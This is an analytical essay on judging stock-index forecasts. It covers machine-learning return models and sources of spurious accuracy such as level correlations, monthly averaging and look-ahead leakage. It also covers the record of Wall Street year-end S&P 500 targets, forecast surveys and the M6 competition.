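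Kelly and Malamud's stronger reply is an experiment in which they replaced the real predictors with artificial ones that had the same persistence and correlations but no connection with returns. The model then lost its forecasting power. Nagel had run a similar experiment and found almost the same profits as with the real predictors, but Nagel's artificial predictors were also volatile on the same dates as the real ones. If Kelly and Malamud's were not, both results are consistent with profits that come from holding less stock in turbulent times.

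The two sides also disagree about the original model's lack of an intercept. Kelly and Malamud say they left it out to stop the model from simply learning momentum. Guo and colleagues reply that predictors with nonzero averages can act as an intercept anyway. When they subtracted those averages, the t-statistic of alpha in one of the main versions fell from 3.0 to 1.2. However, the 12-month average explains the original version less completely than it explains their own. After adjusting for it, the original model's alpha still had t-statistics of about 1.8 to 1.9 over the full period.

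Other critics found that the advantage of large models disappears when the researcher averages the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance, or when the predictors contain measurement error. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model, and that enough noise will ruin any model.

Whichever explanation is right, the model is of little use for forecasting an index today. Even with the original version without an intercept, Guo and colleagues found no significant alpha after 1975. The model also forecasts only one month ahead, so a twelve-month recursive path would require forecasts of all 15 variables as well.

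Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, gives a more favourable result for models of this kind. They can beat a forecast of zero excess return if the penalty is large enough, except when the predictive information is spread evenly over all the predictors. If the relation weakens after the training period, the model needs a larger penalty, and the weakening does more harm when there are extra predictors. However, zero is an easy benchmark to beat, because by Welch and Goyal's figures a constant forecast of the average equity premium would have a monthly mean squared error about 0.6% lower.

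### High correlation with the index level

In Upadhyay's test on the Nasdaq at thirty minutes, the correlations between the models' predicted price levels and the actual levels ranged from 0.99969 to 0.99991. The no-change forecast also had a correlation of 0.99991. These correlations are so high because both the forecast and the outcome contain the current price, which is much larger than the change the forecaster is trying to predict.

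The effect is still strong at a year. Suppose an index grows 6% a year with a standard deviation of 15% for fifty years. The log index then varies around its own fifty-year average with a variance of about 0.94, of which 0.75 comes from the trend and 0.19 from random wandering. A one-year no-change forecast has a mean squared error of only 0.0261, so

R² of the level = 1 − 0.0261/0.94 = 97%

The correlation is about 0.99. The R² calculated from index levels compares the forecast with a constant at the index's average level over the whole fifty years, which no forecaster would use. An R² calculated from returns would be zero or negative for the same forecast.

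Charts can overstate skill in the same way. If someone makes a new one-month forecast every month and joins the forecasts into a line, the line follows the index closely even if each forecast just repeats the latest value, because the line is then the index shifted one month to the right. Average percentage errors also look impressive on their own. With the same volatility, a no-change forecast misses by about 0.75% after one trading day and 3.5% after one month, which someone could present as accuracies of 99% and 96%.

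Measuring correlation separately within short periods can also produce falsely high scores. Upadhyay calculated the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes within each trading day, then averaged the results across days. A simple rule predicting that the price would return to its recent average scored 0.35 at thirty minutes and 0.60 at two hours. After Upadhyay randomly changed the signs of the one-minute returns, which removed any predictable direction, the rule still scored about 95% as high.

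The cause is that nobody knows a period's average until it ends. If the index rises during the year, its low months come before the rise, and if it falls, its high months come before the fall. A rule that predicts lower returns when the index is higher will therefore seem to work within most years. For a random walk with n forecasts in each period, Upadhyay derives the average covariance between this rule and the next change as

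σ²(n − 1) / (2n)

With twelve monthly forecasts a year, this is 0.46σ², even though the index is completely unpredictable. The false relation disappears if the researcher pools all the years before calculating the covariance.

Upadhyay found that the model Moirai forecast volatility at five minutes with errors 2 to 3% smaller than a standard volatility model's. But Moirai had received returns already divided by a weighted average of recent volatility, and that average alone gave better forecasts. A fair test therefore also has to score the simple calculations used to prepare a model's inputs.

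### The chance of a rise

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the direction of the change right. For an index that tends to rise, it increases with the horizon even if the forecaster always predicts a rise. If log growth averages μ a year with standard deviation σ, and years are independent, the log return over h years is

μh + σ√h Z

where Z is a standard normal variable. The return is positive when Z is greater than −μ√h/σ, so

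chance of a rise = Φ(μ√h/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 6% and σ = 15%, the chances are as follows.

| Horizon | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 55% |
| 3 months | 58% |
| 1 year | 66% |
| 2 years | 71% |
| 5 years | 81% |
| 10 years | 90% |

In *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network with decision trees to forecast 14 large US stocks over 30 to 365 trading days. Their model's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 97.6%, but it should be compared with that of a forecast that always predicted a rise, which they also scored.

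| Horizon in trading days | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting a rise | Model's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −0.04 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −0.11 |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% | −0.21 |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.21 |

The model was less accurate than the constant forecast at every horizon. Its R² also got worse as its directional accuracy improved. Both accuracies were far above the 68% that the formula gives for 365 trading days, because the sample came from a long rise in US stocks after the financial crisis. The 14 stocks provide little independent evidence, because stocks tend to rise and fall together and the test dates covered only about a year, so the 365-day returns from different dates overlapped heavily.

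A forecaster does not have to predict a rise every time to benefit. Suppose the forecaster predicts a rise in a share q of cases, chosen at random, and the index rises in a share p. The expected accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If an index rises over 66% of one-year periods, someone who guesses at random but predicts a rise 90% of the time will be right about 63% of the time. A published accuracy of 63% could therefore come from guessing. A better test is whether the index rose more often after predictions of a rise than after predictions of a fall.

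### Prices averaged over a month

Some monthly series record the average of the month's daily prices instead of the price on the last day. Averaging makes month-to-month changes partly predictable even if the daily prices follow a random walk. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), whom Upadhyay cites, examine how this affects directional accuracy.

Suppose a month has 21 trading days, and daily changes are independent with variance v and no drift. The change from this month's average to next month's has two parts:

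(this month's last price − this month's average) + (next month's average − this month's last price)

At the end of the month, the forecaster can calculate the part in the first brackets. Its variance is about 6.5v, and the variance of the unpredictable part is about 7.5v. Using the last price as the forecast therefore cuts the mean squared error by 46% compared with using the latest monthly average. It also gets the direction right about 74% of the time, although no daily change is predictable.

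A model that sees only the monthly averages still benefits. Successive changes in the averages have a correlation of about 0.25, so last month's change explains about 6% of the variance of the next one. That is more than ten times the R² of a respectable monthly forecast of stock returns. Investors cannot earn this apparent gain because they cannot buy the index at last month's average price.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens. For the average price twelve months ahead, knowing the last daily price cuts the mean squared error by only 2.7%. A large advantage at one month that almost disappears by twelve is a reason to check how the data record monthly prices.

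### Data from after the forecast date

A back-test can also contain later data by accident. Smoothing is a common way for this to happen. Suppose an index closes at 100, 101 and 103 on three successive days, and a researcher replaces the middle value with the three-day average, 101.33. A model that receives this average on the second day, along with the first two prices, can calculate the third price exactly:

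3 × 101.33 − 100 − 101 = 103

An ordinary regression would find this relation easily. Wider averages leak less about any single day, but they still contain later prices.

Decomposition methods split an index into a trend and several faster waves, and many of them use prices from both before and after each date. In *Enhancing Stock Market Forecasting Using Recursive Time Series Decomposition Techniques*, Bareket and Pârv (2023) decomposed the Nasdaq-100, the Dow Jones and the German DAX, then decomposed the resulting waves again. They predicted each wave's value for the next day and added up the predictions. Repeated decomposition gave the best results.

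They sensibly compared their errors with the average size of a daily move, which is almost the same as the error of a no-change forecast. They also trained on earlier dates and tested on later ones. But they do not mention repeating the decomposition for each test date with only the prices available by then. If they decomposed the whole series once, the inputs on each test day contained information about later prices, even though the data were split by date.

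Language models can appear to forecast events that their training text already described. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) report that these models can recall past index levels. If a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2024 to forecast the S&P 500 from January 2020, the training text may already describe that spring's crash and the recovery. Instructing the model to ignore later events does not remove this information, and the researcher cannot easily check whether the instruction worked. Testing only on dates after the training text ends avoids the problem.

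Foundation models for time series carry the same risk, because their training data may include the test series. Upadhyay found no sign of this. On the Nasdaq at thirty minutes, Chronos's error was 1.086 times that of a no-change forecast in years before its training data ended and 1.084 times in later years. Rahimikia and colleagues avoided the problem by training new models for each test year using only data available by then.

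Choosing a model after seeing the results has a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues' most successful penalty, for example, was the best of a wide range over the full sample, and an investor in 1950 could not have known which value to choose. Trying many combinations also produces some good results by luck. When Upadhyay simulated trades on the predicted direction, 7 of the 160 combinations had a statistically significant gain before costs, about as many as chance would produce.

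### How to read a published forecast chart

- Find out when the forecaster made each point. A line of one-month forecasts joined together is not a twelve-month forecast.
- Measure each forecast and outcome as a return from the forecast date, because a correlation or R² of index levels reveals almost nothing.
- Add two lines from the same starting date, one flat and one that grows at the average rate up to then. The forecast has to beat the growing line.
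- Compare directional accuracy with the share of periods in which the index rose.
- Count the periods that do not overlap. Ten years of monthly updates contain only ten separate one-year outcomes.
- Check whether the data are month-end prices or monthly averages.
- Look for later data in the smoothing, the choice of settings and the model's training material.
- Ask how many models, indices and horizons the forecaster tried before choosing this chart.

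## The record of forecasts published in advance

A researcher running a back-test already knows how markets behaved, and this can influence the choice of predictor or period even if every regression uses only earlier data. Forecasts published before the outcome avoid this problem, but a year-ahead forecast gives only one result a year. Including twenty forecasters instead of one adds little evidence, because a crash or a boom makes nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. Most of these forecasts also come from judgment rather than a model run month by month, so they test whether anyone can forecast an index a year ahead by any method.

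### Wall Street's year-end targets

Each December, strategists at investment banks publish the level at which they expect the S&P 500 to end the following year. The longest record of their average forecast, or consensus, comes from the research firm Bespoke Investment Group. Sommer (2024) reports in *Wall St. Is at It Again, Making Irrelevant Market Predictions* that the consensus for 2000 to 2024 averaged a gain of 8.8% and missed the actual change by an average of 14.2 percentage points. SafeHaven's *Full of Bull* gives yearly figures for 2001 to 2015, which the statistician Salil Mehta collected mainly from *Barron's*.

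The table compares these misses with those of two simple forecasts, calculated from the index's calendar-year changes. The last column adds the 9.6% consensus for 2025 that Sommer reports. For 2026, it uses Bloomberg's average target of 7,555, from the Investing.com outlook *S&P 500* (2025), and the index's close of 7,297 on 4 December, from Yardeni's *US MARKET CALL* (2026).

| Forecast | 2001–2015 | 2000–2024 | 2000–2026, to 4 December |
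|---|---|---|---|
| Strategists' consensus | 13.9 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| No change | 14.8 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| A gain of 9% every year | 13.3 | 13.9 | 13.3 |

The strategists beat the no-change forecast and narrowly lost to a constant forecast of a 9% gain. The choice of 9% benefits slightly from hindsight. A constant forecast of 7% would have missed by an average of 14.3 points from 2000 to 2024, about the same as the strategists. Anyone could therefore have gained about the same advantage over the no-change forecast by assuming that markets tend to rise.

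A different group of forecasters compared less favourably with a benchmark that used no hindsight. LeCompte, in *The Annual Business Week Stock Market Forecasts*, averaged the predictions that a total of 199 experts gave the magazine for the years 1997 to 2008. They missed by 18.4% on average, while a forecast that extended the average yearly gain since 1951, updated each year, missed by 14.8%. The period included the internet bubble, its collapse and the crash of 2008, and LeCompte stresses that the sample is small.

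In Mehta's data, three years of falling prices (2001, 2002 and 2008) account for 61% of the strategists' total error. In the other twelve years they missed by 6.9 points on average, compared with 8.2 for a constant forecast of 9%. Over all fifteen years, the strategists' mean squared error was 24% higher than that of the no-change forecast, but their mean absolute error was lower. The ranking differs between the two measures mainly because the strategists predicted gains of 29% for 2001 and 12% for 2008, and the index fell by 13% and 38% respectively.

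### Whether the targets distinguish good years from bad

The consensus never predicted a fall in those 25 years, and the index fell in seven of them. The strategists therefore got the direction right 72% of the time, the same as always predicting a rise. Forecasters who do predict falls have not done better. LeCompte's site has graded 1,206 predictions by 42 well-known commentators since 2022 and counts 41% as right, compared with 62% for always predicting a rise. Ed Yardeni, a usually optimistic strategist, leads the ranking with 71%. His nine-point lead over always predicting a rise is only one standard error, based on an average of about 29 predictions per person.

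The size of the predicted gain has been no more informative. Elfenbein (2017) found in *Wall Street's Year-End Forecasts* that the consensus explained 1% of the variation in the next year's return. In *Let me fix those forecasts for you*, Klement calculated a correlation of 0.0 between strategists' forecasts and returns over the twenty years to 2024. Adding up analysts' forecasts for individual companies gave a correlation of 0.2, but with twenty observations this is less than one standard error from zero. Klement puts the strategists' average forecast at 4.2%, far below Bespoke's 8.8% for a similar period, so the two must have used different surveys or dates.

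Mehta's figures also illustrate the problem with correlations between index levels. From 2001 to 2015, the correlation between predicted and actual values of the S&P 500 was 0.70 for levels but −0.15 for yearly changes.

A good forecast of returns should vary less than the returns themselves, because most of their variation is unpredictable. If a forecast explains a fraction R² of the variance of returns, its standard deviation should be √R² times theirs. Elfenbein found that the strategists' forecasts varied a quarter as much as actual returns, which would be appropriate with an R² of 6%. But the R² that Elfenbein measured was 1%, so the forecasts should have varied only a tenth as much. The strategists therefore changed their forecasts too much for the information they had, although critics often complain that the targets vary too little from year to year.

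The previous year's return explained 59% of the variation in the forecasts. Strategists predicted slightly higher returns than usual after a bad year and slightly lower returns after a good one. Elfenbein summarised the pattern as a rule that the forecast equals 10% minus a fifth of the previous year's return. The rule has fitted less well since he published it. After the 19.4% fall in 2022, it implied a forecast of 13.9% for 2023, but the consensus was 6.2%. After the rise of about 23% in 2024, it implied 5.3% for 2025, but the consensus was 9.6%.

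Strategists also have reasons not to publish the forecast they think most accurate. Some have told Sommer privately that their employers prefer an optimistic outlook. Schwab Asset Management's *Time of the Season … For Year-End Targets* cites career risk, because a target far below the others can damage relations with clients and one far above them can damage credibility. The consensus may therefore reflect less than strategists know, though these incentives could equally hide a lack of knowledge.

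### Two good years and a moving target

The forecasts for 2025 were unusually accurate. The average target was 6,614, according to a Bloomberg column by Jonathan Levin on Advisor Perspectives (2025), and the index ended the year at about 6,846, 3.5% above that target. Levin notes that the consensus had missed by double digits in each of the previous eight years.

During 2025, however, most strategists abandoned these targets. Share prices fell sharply in early April, after President Trump announced large tariffs. Avantis Investors' *2025 Market Forecasters' Report Card* (2025) found that at least 15 of 20 firms cut their targets that month, and that more than half of the new targets implied a fall for the year. Schwab Asset Management reports that the median target in Bloomberg's survey was 6,570 in January, 6,001 in May and 6,538 in October. The index ended the year 4% above the January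 median and 14% above the May median, so the May forecast was much less accurate, although strategists had four more months of information.

Targets tend to follow the index with a delay of about two months, according to data from the broker Piper Sandler in InvestmentNews' *Bullish equity analyst consensus is a worry for some investors* (2025). A chart that always shows the latest target will therefore appear to track the market, so a fair score has to use the forecast made at the start of the period.

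In late December 2025, Bloomberg's average strategist target for 2026 was 7,555, which was 9% above the index. On 4 December 2026 the index was 3.4% below that target and about 5% above its level when the strategists made the forecast. So far, their forecast has been slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast, but no more accurate than a constant forecast of a 9% rise.

The forecast's error also depends on when it is measured. The index reached 7,818 on 6 October, 3.5% above the average target. By 20 November it had dropped to about 6,900, 9% below that target. Within nine weeks the same forecast was slightly too low, then much too high, then slightly too high, but only the index's level on 31 December will enter the record.

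Individual forecasters can come close two years in a row by chance. Christopher Harvey of CIBC Capital Markets predicted 7,007 for the end of 2025 and 7,450 for 2026, according to a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives. The first forecast was 2.4% too high, and the second is currently about 2% too high. Avantis counted six of twenty firms within three percentage points of the outcome as of late November 2025. If six of twenty came that close every year purely by chance, about two would do so in any two consecutive years.

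Kunimoto (2026) found in *Nobody Knows Anything* that Goldman Sachs's original targets since 2015 were too low in eight of eleven years and came within 3% of the outcome only once.

### The targets for 2027

In early December 2026, *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) listed twelve firms' targets for the end of 2027. The targets ranged from 7,800 to 9,000, or 6.9% to 23.3% above the close on 4 December. *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) reports that one chief investment officer predicted 10,000.

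The random-walk formula gives a wider range. With average log growth of 6% a year, estimated from fifty years of data, and a standard deviation of 15%, the 80% interval for one year ahead runs from about 6,380 to 9,410, with a median of 7,750.

| Index a year after 4 December 2026 | Probability under the random walk |
|---|---|
| Below 7,297 (a fall) | 35% |
| 7,297 to 7,800 | 17% |
| 7,800 to 9,000 (within the strategists' range) | 32% |
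| Above 9,000 | 16% |

All twelve targets are above the median, and the index has about a one-in-three chance of ending within their range. The actual frequencies have been similar, though falls were somewhat rarer. Craigs Investment Partners' *What is Wall Street expecting in 2026* reports that US shares fell in 20 of 75 years and rose by more than 20% in 16.

The spread of the targets is much narrower because each strategist publishes a central forecast. It measures how much they disagree about the centre and leaves out the shocks that none of them can foresee. The outcome would be just as uncertain if all twelve had agreed on 8,300.

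Klement suggests a simple fix: adding a margin of two standard errors, based on past misses, on either side of the forecast. For 2025, this turned a predicted rise of 9.1% into a range from a 29% fall to a 47% rise. Nineteen of the previous twenty outcomes lay within such ranges, as expected for a 95% interval. This is a generous test because Klement used the same twenty outcomes to set the width.

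### Outlooks that name events

Banks and advisory firms also publish long outlooks that describe the year's likely events. Erika Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama who runs a geopolitical advisory firm, graded 135 outlooks that fifteen institutions published over a decade. A second researcher scored every outlook independently. In her *Fortune* commentary *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) reports that 16% of the outlooks named the event that went on to move markets, and only three explained how it would affect a portfolio.

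These figures suggest that the outlooks are of little practical use, but the figures lack a benchmark. Somebody has to decide afterwards which event moved markets, and a long enough list of risks will often include it. It would be fairer to compare the outlooks with a standard list of risks repeated every year.

Mouynes also writes that year-end S&P 500 targets did worse than a coin flip, citing two years. Strategists expected a gain in both. The index fell 19% in 2022 and rose 24% in 2023, so in the second year they got the direction right but the size badly wrong. The 25-year record is a better guide, and over that period the strategists matched a forecast that always predicts a rise.

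### Economists, finance chiefs and households

The Livingston Survey has collected forecasts from US economists since 1946, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it twice a year. The survey's December 2025 report gives the first two of three successive forecasts of the S&P 500 for the end of 2026, and the June 2026 report gives the third.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for end of 2026 | Index on 4 December 2026 |
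|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 6,210 | 17.5% above forecast |
| December 2025 | 6,990 | 4.4% above forecast |
| June 2026 | 7,560 | 3.5% below forecast |

Like the strategists' targets, the forecast rose after the index did. The economists also expect much slower growth than in the past. In December 2025 they predicted a gain of 4.2% during 2027, and in June 2026 they predicted only 1.6%.

Söderlind (2007) tested the survey's median forecasts for 1952 to 2005, using the predicted change between six and twelve months after each survey. According to LeCompte, the economists seemed to believe that prices partly reverse their earlier moves, and they tended to predict the largest gains during recessions. Their forecasts were less accurate than the historical average, even though this approach was roughly consistent with evidence on mean reversion.

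He, Li and Zhou (2023) compared the Livingston Survey with a quarterly survey of chief financial officers and a combination of household surveys. Accounts of their results differ. Swedroe, in *On the Value of Market Strategist Forecasts*, writes that none of the three beat a forecast based on past average returns. Klement, in *We really are bad at forecasting*, writes that the chief financial officers did marginally better than the benchmark, which he describes as a repeat of the previous year's return. Both writers agree that the surveys had at best very little value. Klement adds that portfolios built on any of them had a lower Sharpe ratio than the market.

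A persistent bias could explain much of this. Klement reports average forecasts of 3.8% a year for the economists, 4.0% for the finance chiefs and 6.7% for households, against an average market return of 8.9%. If the economists' forecasts were 5.1 points too low every year, that would add 0.051², or 0.0026, to their mean squared error. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 15%, this is about 12% of their variance. Part of the gap may come from dividends, which a forecast of the index level leaves out. A constant bias is easy to correct, and a forecast with one could still distinguish good years from bad.

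Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six surveys of US investors' expectations with the returns that followed. The surveys agreed closely with each other, so the answers were more than noise. Investors expected high returns after prices had risen and when the market was expensive relative to dividends. Returns after periods of high expectations tended to be lower than usual, so if the expectations contained any information about future returns, high expectations were a sign of low returns. The surveys cover few separate market cycles, and investor optimism changes slowly along with valuations, so this result has the same statistical weaknesses as the regressions on dividend yields.

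Other evidence suggests that some respondents simply report the historical average. *What to Expect when Expecting Returns* (Delikouras, 2023) examines a household survey for 2000 to 2003 and the survey of finance chiefs for 2004 to 2018. In both, expectations were almost constant and did not respond to information such as the dividend yield. Their average was statistically indistinguishable from the average return since 1928. This test is loose because the average of even ninety years of returns has a standard error of about 2 points, so expectations could have been 3 points below the historical average and still passed.

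### How often outcomes fell within stated ranges

The finance chiefs in the survey also give an 80% interval for the S&P 500's return over the next year. They think the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low figure and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the high one. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, found that the actual return fell between the two figures only 36% of the time.

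In a normal distribution, an interval that contains 36% of outcomes extends 0.47 standard deviations either side of the centre, compared with 1.28 for an 80% interval. If the finance chiefs' central forecasts were right on average, their intervals were little more than a third as wide as they should have been. If outcomes had a standard deviation of 15%, the intervals extended about 7 percentage points either side of the centre instead of 19.

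Intervals this narrow at one year could also explain why the finance chiefs' ten-year ranges looked so wide in Pástor and Stambaugh's comparison.

By 2018 the survey had collected 14,800 forecasts from more than 2,800 finance chiefs. Their average forecast was about 5%, the same as the average return over the period, but their intervals were still far too narrow. Respondents usually widened their next interval after a return fell outside the previous one, but not by enough to correct the problem. Forecasters can be right on average and still badly misjudge risk, and readers cannot detect that misjudgment when a forecaster gives only a central path.

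The evidence is weaker than the large number of forecasts suggests, because all respondents in the same quarter were predicting the same one-year return, and the periods predicted in successive quarters overlap by nine months. The data therefore contain fewer than twenty separate one-year outcomes, including the crash of 2008 and the rebound of 2009. Still, the gap between the intended 80% coverage and the actual 36% is hard to attribute to two exceptional years. If the intervals were correctly calibrated, the chance that they would contain seven or fewer of eighteen independent one-year returns would be well below one in a thousand.

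### Asset managers' long-run forecasts

Large asset managers publish forecasts of average returns over much longer periods, often around ten years, to help pension funds and other clients divide their money between stocks and bonds. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), in *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios*, collected these forecasts and compared them with valuations. Asset managers expected a higher equity premium when stocks were cheap relative to dividends or earnings, while households in Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys expected a lower one.

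Funds whose managers expected a higher US equity premium also held significantly more US stocks, which suggests that the managers acted on their published forecasts and did not issue them only as marketing.

It is much harder to tell whether the managers' ten-year forecasts are accurate. They follow the same logic as the valuation-based models of Ma, Marshall and colleagues, but twenty or thirty years of forecasts can be checked against only two or three separate ten-year outcomes, however many managers contribute.

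### The M6 competition

Live competitions leave forecasters little choice over what to publish. The organiser sets the dates, the assets and the scoring method, and losing entries stay in the record. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran one such contest, the M6 competition, over twelve four-week rounds in 2022 and early 2023. It covered 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually track an index.

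In each round, the teams predicted how every asset's return would rank among the hundred. They gave the probability that it would finish in the lowest fifth, the next fifth, and so on. For one asset, the score was

RPS = (1/5) Σ (F(k) − O(k))², summed over k = 1, …, 5

where F(k) is the stated probability of finishing in the lowest k fifths and O(k) is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of each fifth, which produces an average score of 0.16 without using any data.

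Only about 23% of the 163 teams beat this benchmark over the whole competition. Guessing makes the score worse on average, so half the teams would not be expected to beat the benchmark by luck. Suppose a team moves 10 percentage points of probability from the lowest fifth to the highest for an asset it has no information about. Each of the first four values of F(k) is then too low by 0.1, which adds 4 × 0.1²/5 = 0.008 to the expected score, making it 5% worse. Most teams probably had too little information to make up for the noise in their forecasts, like the regressions that lost to the historical average.

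The contest provides less evidence about forecasting an index, because ranking assets against each other removes the movement they share. A team could also do well by knowing only which assets are volatile, not which will rise. Volatile stocks finish more often in the top and bottom fifths, so a team can improve its score by moving probability for those stocks from the middle to both ends.
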